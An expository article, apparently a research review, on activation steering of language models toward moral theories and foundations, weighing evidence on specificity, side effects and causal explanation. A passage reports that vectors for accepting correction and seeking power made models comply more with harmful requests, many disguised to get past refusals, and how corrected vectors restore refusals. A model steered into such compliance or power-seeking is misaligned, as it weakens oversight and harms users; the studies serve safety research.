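Xu and Sun counted a specificity of 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the grader's six-point total, as large enough to be useful. They used an equivalence test to look for evidence that the true value lies below this margin. A non-significant result on an ordinary test would not show this, because there might have been too little data to detect a difference.

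They first applied the test to eight situations they had not used to build the vectors. Prompting the models to use one theory or the other separated the scores by 0.74 to 0.98 points. For the vectors, all six combinations of method and positive dose fell below the margin in every model. Two more sets, of eight and sixteen situations, gave the same result for the averaged vectors at the larger dose. Over all 32 situations, the specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

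In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy and appealed to fairness and due process, and the grader scored its answer 0.83 for both Kant and utility. When told to reason as a Kantian, it wrote about universal laws and scored 1 for Kant and 0 for utility. When steered with either vector, it repeated its original answer with a few phrases changed, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

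At the smaller dose, about a fifth of the averaged pairs of vectors in Llama and OLMo, and 59% in Qwen, produced word-for-word identical answers. These figures don't depend on the grader, since identical answers must receive identical scores. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way. In Qwen, most of them were the same as the unsteered answer.

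The Qwen result points to a weakness in the main experiment, where the vectors often did very little. The larger dose was 20% of the usual hidden-state length in Llama but only 5% in Qwen. Three settings raised their own theory's score by about 0.09 or 0.10 on four trial situations but lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07 in the first set of new situations. Vectors that have little effect will also differ little in their effects. The main experiment is therefore good evidence that these vectors don't have the effects their names suggest, and weaker evidence that they work through something the theories share. The geometry of the vectors and the runs at larger doses matter more for the second claim.

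### How much the two vectors share

Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that separates them. Write the Kantian vector as s + d and the utilitarian vector as s − d, where

s = (v_K + v_U) / 2 and d = (v_K − v_U) / 2

Let both vectors have length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The squared length of v_K − v_U is then 1 + 1 − 2c. Halving the vector divides its squared length by four, so the length of d is

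ρ = √((1 − c) / 2)

If c is 0.875, ρ is √0.0625, or 0.25. If each hidden state had only two numbers, the Kantian vector could be (0.97, 0.25) and the utilitarian vector (0.97, −0.25). The two vectors have the same large first component and differ only in the sign of the small second component.

The real vectors are much like this. Their average cosine is 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, and ρ ranges from 0.22 to 0.28. If small edits have proportional effects, the pair will have only about a quarter of the specificity of an equally large edit along d alone.

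To find out what the shared component represents, Xu and Sun compared it with the effects of other instructions on the hidden state. At every layer, it was closer to the effect of asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to the effect of adding an unrelated paragraph as long as the definitions. Three other moral theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics, also shared the component. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective share a component that has a cosine of about 0.7 with it, so it is not specific to ethics.

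It is therefore more proportionate to describe the Kantian vector as mostly carrying "a request to apply some framework" than "Kantian reasoning". In the biologists' terms, the vector is closer to a permissive cause than an instructive one. The request isn't quite neutral, however, because adding the shared part alone moved answers towards Kant in all three models, although the effect was clearly larger than that of a random vector of the same length only in OLMo.

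### Tones and the separating direction

The same method might fail for any pair of concepts, and then the result would be only weak evidence about moral theories. Xu and Sun therefore built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between these two vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5, so by the same formula the part that separates them makes up at least half of each vector's length. The table gives the specificity of each pair when the researchers added the vectors at their natural length (how far the instruction itself moves the hidden state) and at twice that length.

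| Pair of vectors | Dose (natural lengths) | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian and utilitarian, built from definitions | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Kantian and utilitarian, built from definitions | 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Kantian and utilitarian, built from names alone | 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic, built from names alone | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
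| Optimistic and pessimistic, built from names alone | 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At twice their natural length, the tone vectors passed the test in every model, and another grader agreed. Each vector moved the answers towards its own tone. The moral vectors reached the margin only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it more. At double length, the moral vectors also reduced answer quality beyond the limits Xu and Sun had set.

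The contrast is less clear at the natural length. The tone vectors came from instructions that only named the tone, so the fairest comparison is with the moral vectors built from names alone. Those scored 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08, not far below the tone vectors' 0.05, 0.17 and 0.11. The large gap appears only when the dose doubles, and the table has no name-only moral vectors at that dose. The tone result shows that a vector can pass the test, but leaves some doubt about how much the moral theories differ from tone.

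One way to avoid problems from the shared part is to steer along d alone. At its natural length, d recovered only about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved. A random vector as long as the original moral vectors recovered about as much, because disturbances of that size tend to lower the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. At four times the natural length, directions built to separate the theories recovered 19% to 43%, compared with at most 13% for random vectors of comparable length. The models' hidden states therefore contain a direction that favours one theory over the other, but steering along it separates the theories much less than prompting does.

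Xu and Sun also tried copying the prompted state more directly. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state of the neutral prompt's last token with the one it has under the Kantian instruction. The model's next-token prediction then matched the prompted model's exactly, but the answers that followed recovered at most a tenth of the separation, and the Kantian and utilitarian replacements often led to the same answer. This is probably because a prompted model can keep attending to the instruction as it writes, and no single position holds everything the instruction contributes.

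### Limits of the test

One experiment of this size gives the strict view only qualified support. Only the averaged vectors at one dose were tested on all 32 situations. The other results rest on eight, which makes them imprecise. At the natural length, Xu and Sun could not place several moral pairs above or below the margin because the estimates were too uncertain. The second grader agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian score, although it put every pair it checked on the same side of the margin. The prompting results show that the scores can detect a large difference between the theories, but they might miss a small one.

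The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may separate moral theories more cleanly. The main experiment edited a single layer, while steering researchers often search for the best layer in each model. When Xu and Sun tried other layers, one of 24 combinations of model, layer and dose reached the margin, at 0.09 in Llama's layer 26. Neighbouring layers did not, so this may be a chance result. Adding vectors at three layers together worked much like a larger dose at one. They did not test interventions trained to separate the theories, which might succeed where simple addition cannot.

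### Steering between frameworks

*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) reports a method that is designed around the difference between the theories and appears to do better. The study used three older chat models, Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B, and everyday moral conflicts posted on Reddit.

In each layer, several attention heads collect information from earlier tokens, and thousands of feed-forward units then process it. The researchers looked for heads whose output predicted the right answers to both deontological and utilitarian test questions, and for units associated with only one of the theories. To favour utilitarianism, they recomputed the units associated only with deontology as though those heads had contributed nothing. This raised the share of utilitarian answers in Llama from 61% to 84%, and the opposite edit lowered it to 18%. In Vicuna, the edit meant to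 favour utilitarianism instead lowered the share from 82% to 60%.

For finer control, they recorded the hidden states that each edit produced and looked for directions along which one edit's states varied much more than the other's. Suppose the utilitarian and deontological states both have a variance of 9 along one direction, but variances of 4 and 1 along another. The ratios of utilitarian to deontological variance are 1 and 4, so the method picks the second direction for utilitarianism, even though the utilitarian states vary less along it. This technique, which comes from the analysis of brain recordings, keeps variation common to both theories from dominating the result.

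The last step sets the balance between the two directions. A user who wants 80% utilitarianism and 20% deontology supplies those weights, and the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that produces

(position along D) − (position along U) = log(0.2 / 0.8) / k

where D and U are the two directions and k is a scaling constant. With k = 1, the state ends up 1.39 units further along U than along D, whatever the scenario. Unlike ordinary steering, this fixes the value of the difference, as Woodward's first condition requires. Over eleven settings from 0% to 100%, the measured share of utilitarianism differed from the requested share by an average of about 2 percentage points in Llama, 5 in Vicuna and 9 in Yi.

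These figures are impressive, but their meaning depends on how the effect was measured. The prompt required a verdict and then one sentence of explanation beginning "From a", followed by the name of one of the theories. Yuan and colleagues compared the probability of the first token of "utilitarianism" with that of "deontology", or counted which name appeared. The two shares add up to 100%, so a rise in one appears as a fall in the other. They also discarded answers that analysed both theories, which are the answers that would reveal a vector strengthening both. In Llama they discarded only about 1% of answers under the simpler form of control, so this probably had little effect on the result.

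The test may also be circular. The researchers assigned feed-forward units to a theory by measuring how closely each unit's weights matched the model's output direction for the theory's name. They then judged success by how often the model produced that name. An intervention that made the model more likely to write "utilitarianism" without changing its reasons would score well.

In one of two checks on the reasons, Yuan and colleagues asked raters whether the explanation in a steered answer matched the theory it named. The raters said yes for 81 of 100 answers from Llama and 85 of 100 from Vicuna. But they could see the theory's name, and an appeal to fairness or harm can seem to fit either theory. Hiding the name and asking which theory the reasons came from would have been a harder test.

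The other check is more convincing. The researchers asked Llama to choose between never violating rights and maximising welfare even if that violates a right. Neither option named a theory, and the model answered only A or B. Over 495 answers per setting, the model chose the welfare option 60.2% of the time when the researchers requested 60% utilitarianism, and 13.3% of the time when they requested 20%. A method that only promoted the theories' names would be unlikely to produce this pattern. However, the check used a single question about general principles and always labelled the welfare option B, so it provides little evidence of how the model reasons through a particular conflict.

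Xu and Sun present their weak results along the separating direction as evidence about Yuan and colleagues' approach, but the two interventions differ considerably. Xu and Sun's direction is the difference between two averages. Yuan and colleagues subtract each set's average before they compute their directions, which removes that difference. They also edit 25 of Llama's 32 layers at every token the model writes. When they edited only the best single layer, the average error rose to about 10 percentage points. Xu and Sun's findings therefore don't refute the claim of calibrated control, but they show why scoring both theories in the written reasons would test it better.

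Shi's *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) does not rely on the theories' names. According to Xu and Sun, Shi found a direction that separates questions framed around rules from those framed around consequences, and steering along it changed the models' verdicts. A changed verdict is closer to moral behaviour than a changed label, but attributing it to the framing requires more evidence. Xu and Sun object that Shi had no competing framing as a control. They also report that the probes Shi used to read the framing from hidden states worked only partly on new phrasings. If the steering direction has the same weakness, some of its effect on the verdicts may come from the wording of the original questions rather than a preference for rules or consequences.

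## The view that side effects reveal how moral judgement is organised

On both views so far, a side effect is at best harmless, but on a third view it is evidence of how moral judgement is organised. Asking for a vector that changes only the moral answer assumes that the model has a moral part that can be changed on its own, and it may not have one. Its moral verdicts might depend on the same internal states as its caution, honesty and handling of upset users. If so, a true explanation of the verdicts would also show which other behaviours change with them.

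Doctors think about hormones in this way. Too much thyroid hormone speeds up the heart, reduces weight and makes people anxious. Physiology predicts the racing heart, so doctors don't treat it as a reason to doubt that the hormone controls metabolism. On this view, side effects are a problem for a steering experiment only when the proposed explanation failed to predict them.

But researchers have to predict a side effect before they test for it, because someone who finds that a care vector also makes the model wordy can always say afterwards that care and wordiness belong together in this model.

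Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, made predictions in advance. They argue that a model's values form a causal graph, so changing one value also changes those downstream of it. They gave two small models a questionnaire on 17 values. The models played about 100 invented characters as they answered, while the experimenters amplified one sparse feature at a time. An algorithm then inferred from 2,525 sets of scores which values influence which. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a second graph based on Schwartz's theory of human values.

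Both graphs, the inferred one and the one based on Schwartz's theory, were tested on new characters and new questions. When feature steering changed a value in Llama-3-8B, the values downstream of it in the inferred graph changed 74% of the time and the other values 46% of the time. In Gemma-2B the figures were 57% and 51%, so the graph hardly helped predict which values would change. In the graph based on Schwartz's theory, the downstream values changed less often than the others in both models (49% against 55% in Llama, 43% against 53% in Gemma). The side effects in Llama therefore had a pattern, but not the one that human psychology would suggest. The inferred graph explains only part of these side effects, because about half of the values that should have stayed fixed according to it also changed.

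### How the models arrange the moral foundations

Side effects may follow from the way a model arranges its moral concepts, and we can also study that arrangement directly. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined it for six foundations (the usual five and liberty) in three open base models from the OLMo family. For each foundation, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. The probe gives a weight to each number in the hidden state, and together the weights form a direction from neutral sentences towards moral ones.

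The six directions were between identical and perpendicular, so the models distinguished between the foundations but also represented something they had in common. In the smallest model, the average cosine between two foundations was about 0.26, an angle of 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson used the same method to build directions for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, and their average cosine was only 0.013.

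An overlap of 0.26 is substantial. Suppose each direction is a unit vector made up of a part common to all six and a part of its own that is perpendicular to all the other parts. The cosine between any two directions is then the squared length of the common part, so that part has length √0.26, or about 0.51. A push along the care direction would therefore also be a push about half as large along the part the foundations share. The vectors for rival moral theories overlap far more than this.

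Steering vectors for the foundations probably overlap more than the probes do. When Reblitz-Richardson subtracted averages instead of training probes, the average cosine at the first layer rose from 0.22 to 0.41. Contrasting every concept with the same neutral sentences also creates overlap, and vectors built that way for six non-moral concepts had an average cosine of 0.53. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* subtracts averages and uses the same neutral sentences for every foundation, so some of the overlap between its vectors may come from the method.

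It is also unclear whether the common part is moral or emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves the question open. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and the non-moral set contained only one emotional concept, sentiment, so it could not show whether several emotional concepts would overlap in the same way. The two readings predict different side effects, since steering towards emotional weight should change a film review as well as a moral verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* reports a direction that lowered moral and non-moral evaluations alike, which is a reason to take the emotional reading seriously.

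The foundations also account for little of how the models represent dilemmas. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each setting two foundations against each other. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. At the layer where the fit was best, about 12% of a dilemma's direction (measured by squared length) lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for foundations the dilemma did not involve. Part of the remainder probably reflects differences in writing style, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the foundation sentences were plain statements.

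All this describes where the directions lie. Reblitz-Richardson's steering checks had no random-vector control, so they add little about which behaviours would change together.

### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

Ong and colleagues measured that on a much larger scale. Their 67 behaviours come from seven areas of an assistant's work, including coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety. They built a vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. This left 52 vectors in each of two Gemma-3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

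They steered with each vector at five doses on 96 prompts, which ranged from "Book me a flight" to borderline questions about computer security, and collected four answers to each prompt at each dose. A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 ratings of a behaviour. The slope is the change in rating per unit of steering. The average slope over all prompts fills one cell of what they call a cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Multiplying a slope by the width of the dose range gives the total change. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, going from the lowest to the highest dose of the initiative vector raised the rating for giving examples by 0.91 points.

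Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Random vectors barely moved the ratings even at 7.5 times the usual dose, so simply disturbing the model is not enough to produce these effects. However, this control covered only six conditions and one random seed.

The side effects are highly organised, with a single axis accounting for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Answers at one end contain unrequested suggestions, examples and explanations built up in stages, while answers at the other end are terse. Many of the side effects are therefore versions of one effect, in which steering makes the answer more or less elaborate. The ratings reflect more than length, which explains at most 19% of the variation, and the axis remained when Ong and colleagues removed length's influence from the ratings.

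This supports the idea that side effects have a structure, but the structure has no obvious connection with morality. The 67 behaviours include refusing requests and detecting harmful intent, but no moral verdicts. In the Gemma models, the side effects on safety behaviours lie mostly off the main axis, while in Qwen they lie largely along it, so even the side effects closest to morality differ between model families. The main axis is still a problem for moral experiments that grade free text, because a more elaborate answer has more chances to earn marks for applying and defending a moral standard.

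The main axis is also much weaker in the models' ordinary answers. Without steering, the strongest pattern among the 67 ratings accounted for only 9% to 10% of their variance, and it had little in common with the axis found under steering. This shows, as Ong and colleagues argue, that the axis doesn't come from the judge or from the choice of behaviours. But it also suggests that many behaviours that change together under steering do not usually vary together without it. The percentages with and without steering describe different kinds of variation, so the comparison is rough. Even so, anyone who takes side effects as a guide to the model's organisation has to explain why its ordinary answers show so little of that organisation.

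### Why overlap is a poor guide to side effects

Side effects often can't be predicted by the simplest method, which is to measure the cosine between two steering vectors and expect similar vectors to have similar effects. The cosine is the same whichever vector is applied, but steering towards one behaviour can increase a second while steering towards the second reduces the first. In the cross-effect matrix, this happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of these opposite effects reappeared when Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves.

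The cosine between A and B equals the cosine between B and A, so it cannot correctly predict two effects with opposite signs.

Opposite effects are possible because the vector that produces a behaviour need not match the direction in later hidden states that goes with a high rating for it. Call the added vector v and the later direction r. With two numbers per hidden state, and ignoring any change between the layers, suppose that

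- thoroughness has v = (1, 0) and r = (1, −0.5)
- admitting uncertainty has v = (0, 1) and r = (0.5, 1)

The effect of steering one behaviour on another is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the first behaviour's v and the second behaviour's r. Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. The thoroughness vector also raises the admission of uncertainty by 0.5, while the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The two vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine of 0 would predict no side effect in either direction.

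Ong and colleagues turned this idea into a forecast. From fewer than 2,100 unsteered answers per model, they trained a probe for each behaviour at a layer four or five layers after the point of steering. They also fitted a linear map, W, that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one. The forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(W v_i) · r_j

where r_j is the probe for behaviour j. The map carries the vector forward to the later layer, and the probe estimates what the change would do to the rating. The method needs no steered answers and works even for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

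Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held out. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast direction was right 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference between the two methods was too small to be statistically clear. Cosine can still be right about most pairs, because most do not have opposite effects. The new method had a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a vector. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect than a forecast based only on which behaviours tend to change a lot under any steering.

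The forecasts are probably the best evidence for the third view. Both the map and the probes come from unsteered answers, so at least some side effects must follow from how the model ordinarily processes text. But the forecasts were only partly accurate. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39, whereas the measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.8 or 0.9.

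### Whether side effects belong to the vector

The forecast also depends on v, the vector that the experimenter happened to build. The main objection to the third view is therefore that a side effect may be evidence about the vector and not about the model. A different vector for the same behaviour might have had different side effects, or none.

Vectors depend heavily on the examples used to build them. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the foundation directions in the largest model from a separate set of scenarios that psychologists had validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation were generally less alike (cosines of 0.07 to 0.21) than directions for different foundations built from the same dataset (average cosine of about 0.4 or more). The new set had only five scenarios per foundation, so random error must account for some of the mismatch. Reblitz-Richardson rightly stresses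 that the cosines were positive for all six foundations, but a care vector built from one dataset could easily have different side effects from one built from the other.

Sometimes the examples used to build a vector mix two concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations* at least tried to match its sets of examples for tone, but many concepts are hard to separate in text. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that warmth and flattery remained entangled even after their vectors were made perpendicular, and attributed this to examples that showed both traits. Hardly any examples were warm without being flattering. A warmth vector built from them would carry some flattery even if the model could represent the two separately.

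The interference also depends on the layer. According to *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for the same two tones can be almost perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Steering at a different layer therefore doesn't necessarily remove the interference.

Other results suggest that interference between vectors depends partly on the model itself. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) added vectors for two character traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 traits. In 40 pairs, none of which included a trait that came naturally to the model, the vectors suppressed each other's effects. If interference came only from adding vectors together, it should not depend on the model's existing character in this way.

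Making vectors perpendicular has had mixed results. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made vectors for the "Big Five" personality traits perpendicular to varying degrees in two models. They concluded that the traits remain slightly coupled, which limits independent control. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trained five vectors one after another so that they were nearly perpendicular, and reports independent control of several traits. Perpendicular vectors can still have side effects, as the example of thoroughness and uncertainty showed, so continued interference would not be surprising.

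### Removing a side effect and keeping the target

A more direct test is to look for a vector that produces the intended effect without the side effect. If one exists, the two effects can occur separately in the model.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found such vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The original vectors made three open models more likely to comply with harmful requests, many of them disguised to get past the model's refusals. Li and Kasneci corrected each vector v by subtracting its component along a single learned direction r of length one:

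v* = v − (r · v) r

They trained r to restore refusals of harmful requests. The training also had to keep the target behaviour close to what the original vector produced, without making the model start refusing harmless requests.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded was 1.5% without steering, 12.5% with the original vectors and 2.3% with the corrected ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 9.0%, 26.8% and 7.5%. The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original vectors' effect on the target, depending on the model. Subtracting the known refusal direction instead left the success rate at 10.8% in Llama and 18.8% in Qwen2.5-14B. This fits Ong and colleagues' finding that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals.

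At least in these models, much of the damage to safety came from a part of the vector that can be removed. But removing that part doesn't always leave refusals as they were before steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests succeeded 24.5% of the time without steering and 15.7% with the corrected vectors. The lower rate is good for safety, but it is still a side effect.

The component to remove is also close to the one to keep. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit that protected the target in Llama, the vector for accepting correction lowered its target score by 1.34 points on a ten-point scale, instead of raising it by 1.75. Dropping both limits lowered the score by 4.15 points and made the model refuse about half of the harmless borderline requests.

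Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that steered the moral foundations) changed the model as well in *STR*. They replaced the feed-forward part of one layer with a transcoder, a network that does a similar job using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained the transcoder so that steering would strengthen the target, again accepting correction, without changing the answers to harmful requests, and so that the model would behave as before without steering. Then they froze the transcoder and built ordinary steering vectors for it.

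They compared this with *OPIUM* (2026), a method that leaves the model unchanged and optimises the vector for both the target and safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on three safety tests not used in training.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.4 | 10.9 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary vector, original model | 45.9 | 32.8 | 25.8 |
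| *OPIUM* vector, original model | 38.9 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Ordinary vector, replaced layer | 14.5 | 12.3 | 14.4 |

Changing the vector removed almost the whole side effect in Llama but left 70% to 80% of it in the Gemma models, where only replacing the layer brought the rate close to normal. In both Gemma models, all three steered versions favoured accepting correction more than the unsteered original did, so none lost the intended effect.

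The side effect in Llama seems to have come from the vector. The case that it came from the model in Gemma is weaker, because the failure of one optimisation method does not show that no clean vector exists, and Li and Kasneci did not try their method on Gemma. The comparison also changes more than the layer, since the vectors for the replacement act on 256 of its sparse features instead of the ordinary hidden state.

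Even if replacing a layer eliminated the side effects of steering, this would reveal little about the original model. An engineer can rebuild a radio so that the volume and tone controls no longer interfere, but the new radio won't show how the old one was wired. The model with the replaced layer was also not quite equivalent to the original, since even without steering, the replacement raised Gemma-3-12B's preference for accepting correction from 73% to 78%.

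### What a successful removal shows

Some simple geometry suggests that removing one side effect should usually be easy. Let d be the direction for the target and f the direction for another concept, both of length one, with cosine c between them. The shift

Δ = (d − c f) / (1 − c²)

moves the hidden state by 1 along d and by 0 along f. Its length is 1/√(1 − c²). With the average overlap of 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found, a shift that moves care and leaves fairness alone needs to be only about 4% longer than a shift straight along care. If all six foundations overlap equally, leaving the other five alone takes a shift about 9% longer.

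These figures describe positions along directions, and behaviour may not follow them exactly. But they show why one successful removal is weak evidence that a model has a separate moral part, because whenever two directions differ, some shift will change the position along one without changing the position along the other.

A model has far more than six concepts, however, and no shift can leave all of them alone. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the directions that steering was not meant to affect. If steering turns a hidden state h into x, the damage is

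(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where the matrix Σ sets how costly it is to move in each direction. They estimate Σ from the model's hidden states on ordinary text, so moving along directions the model uses heavily costs more. Their method then finds the x that reaches a chosen alignment with the target at the lowest cost. The measure seems to capture something real, because accuracy on six benchmarks fell closely in step with it in Qwen2.5-14B.

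This suggests that side effects depend on both the model and the vector. For a given amount of steering, the lowest possible damage depends on how the model arranges its concepts, and any damage above that minimum comes from the choice of vector. Comparing several vectors for the same target would help to separate these two sources, because side effects that appear with only one vector are poor evidence about the model.

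A removable side effect also does not show that the two behaviours are normally separate. Most people blink with both eyes at once, but many can learn to wink. Winking shows that the eyelids can move separately, but they still usually move together, and an account of blinking should include this. Similarly, a corrected vector might change a model's concern for others without changing its refusals, even if the two rise and fall together in ordinary conversations. Researchers would have to check whether they vary together across unsteered answers, because a steering vector alone cannot show this.

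## The view that steering gives control without explanation

A fourth view holds that steering can control a model's moral verdicts without explaining them. Even with a vector that met the strictest standard of specificity, changing the verdicts and nothing else, researchers could shift the verdicts without knowing how the model gets from the description of a case to a verdict. On this view, an explanation has to describe that computation, and it has to hold when nobody is steering the model.

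Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that knowing which parts of a network store which variables lets a researcher use those parts to control it, but that a researcher may also be able to control it without knowing what any of its parts store. Steering may therefore show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons. The view rests on two arguments: steering may push a model into states it never reaches by itself, and a direction that can change a verdict may play no part in ordinary verdicts.

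### States the model never reaches by itself

Adding a vector can produce a hidden state that no prompt would produce. The later layers may process this state differently from the states they normally receive.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce states that differ from a model's natural ones. If the natural states for some concept fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also examined three common kinds of intervention on real models, including one that moves states along a difference between averages, as steering does. All three produced states that differed measurably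 from natural ones, even when the model gave the intended answers.

A state that strays from its natural range is harmless if the later layers ignore the direction in which it has strayed, because the output stays the same. It is harmful if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The model may then give the answer the experimenter predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how it ordinarily answers. Grant and colleagues built small artificial examples of this. They stress that a hidden pathway doesn't matter to someone who only wants a different answer, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally reaches one.

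In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues studied natural hidden states in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They rotated a hidden state through a full circle without changing its length, passed the points on the circle through the next layer or layers, and measured how much the layers lengthened the states and how far they spread neighbouring states apart. They found that natural states lie in basins, regions where the layers keep nearby states close together.

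Artificial states behaved differently from natural ones even when they had the same averages and correlations. In the best layer of each model, a rule based only on how much the layer lengthened a state ranked a natural state above an artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time. A hidden state can therefore look normal by the usual statistics and still be one the model would not produce. This makes keeping the steering dose to, say, 20% of the normal length less reassuring.

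Fluent output is also weak evidence that a steered state is a natural one. The more layers the artificial states passed through, the more the model processed them like natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction and think it explains why steered models stay coherent. If they are right, a model can write fluently even when steering has put it in an unnatural state, although incoherent text is still a sign of trouble.

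The same error correction also supports the case for steering, because once the layers have pulled a state back into a natural region, the rest of the computation may be fairly normal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction, one containing states from refusals and the other states from helpful replies. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states for the following, unsteered tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. So the vector seems to have put the model into a condition that it also reaches without steering.

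A larger test suggests that these basins affect what models write. The researchers steered English text towards Chinese, choosing a strength for each token that would move its state to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. The model then produced a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time on a kind of text they had not used for tuning, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength.

The refusal result is only an illustration, and none of these experiments involved moral verdicts. The result also leaves out half of what an explanation needs. Steering a model into its normal state of refusing doesn't show what about a request normally produces that state, just as hot-wiring a car runs the usual starter motor but doesn't show why only the right key turns the lock.

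### A direction the model can do without

Geiger and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, steering might act on a part of the hidden state that has the same value for every input. Suppose one number in the state is always 0, and the model gives the verdict "wrong" whenever this number plus a harm score exceeds 1. Adding 2 to the number turns every verdict into "wrong". But the number can't be the reason the unsteered model condemns theft and accepts borrowing, because it is 0 in both cases.

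Ordinary steering vectors are unlikely to be this bad, since they come from differences between real prompts. The general question is whether the model uses the direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Their test for use is that the model should do worse when an intervention deletes the information.

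Steering does not remove information, even with a negative dose, because it shifts every case by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Removing the information would require giving all cases the same position along the vector, such as their average. If the model still gave them different verdicts, it could not have been relying on that direction alone. This would not show that the model never used the direction, because networks often hold the same information in several places and can work without one of them.

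### Harm and consent in two toy networks

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what goes on inside a complicated system. To apply it, a researcher writes a hypothesis about the network as a small causal model, maps each of the model's variables to a part of the network's hidden state, and checks whether intervening on a variable gives the same result as intervening on the matching part of the network.

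One hypothesis is that a language model calls an act wrong when it harms someone who has not consented. The causal model for this hypothesis has two intermediate variables. Harm depends on the description of the act, and Consent depends on what the affected person said. The verdict is "wrong" only if there is harm and no consent.

Two hypothetical networks each have a hidden state of two numbers. In both, the first number is 1 if the act is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

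- In network A, the second number is 1 if there is no consent. The verdict is "wrong" if the two numbers add up to more than 1.5.
- In network B, the second number is 1 only if there is harm without consent. The verdict is "wrong" if this number is above 0.5.

| Case | Harm | Consent | Verdict | State in A | State in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana tattoos Ben, who asked her to | yes | yes | acceptable | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
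| 2. Ana tattoos Ben, who told her not to | yes | no | wrong | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3. Ana waves to Ben, who asked her to | no | yes | acceptable | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4. Ana waves to Ben, who told her not to | no | no | acceptable | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

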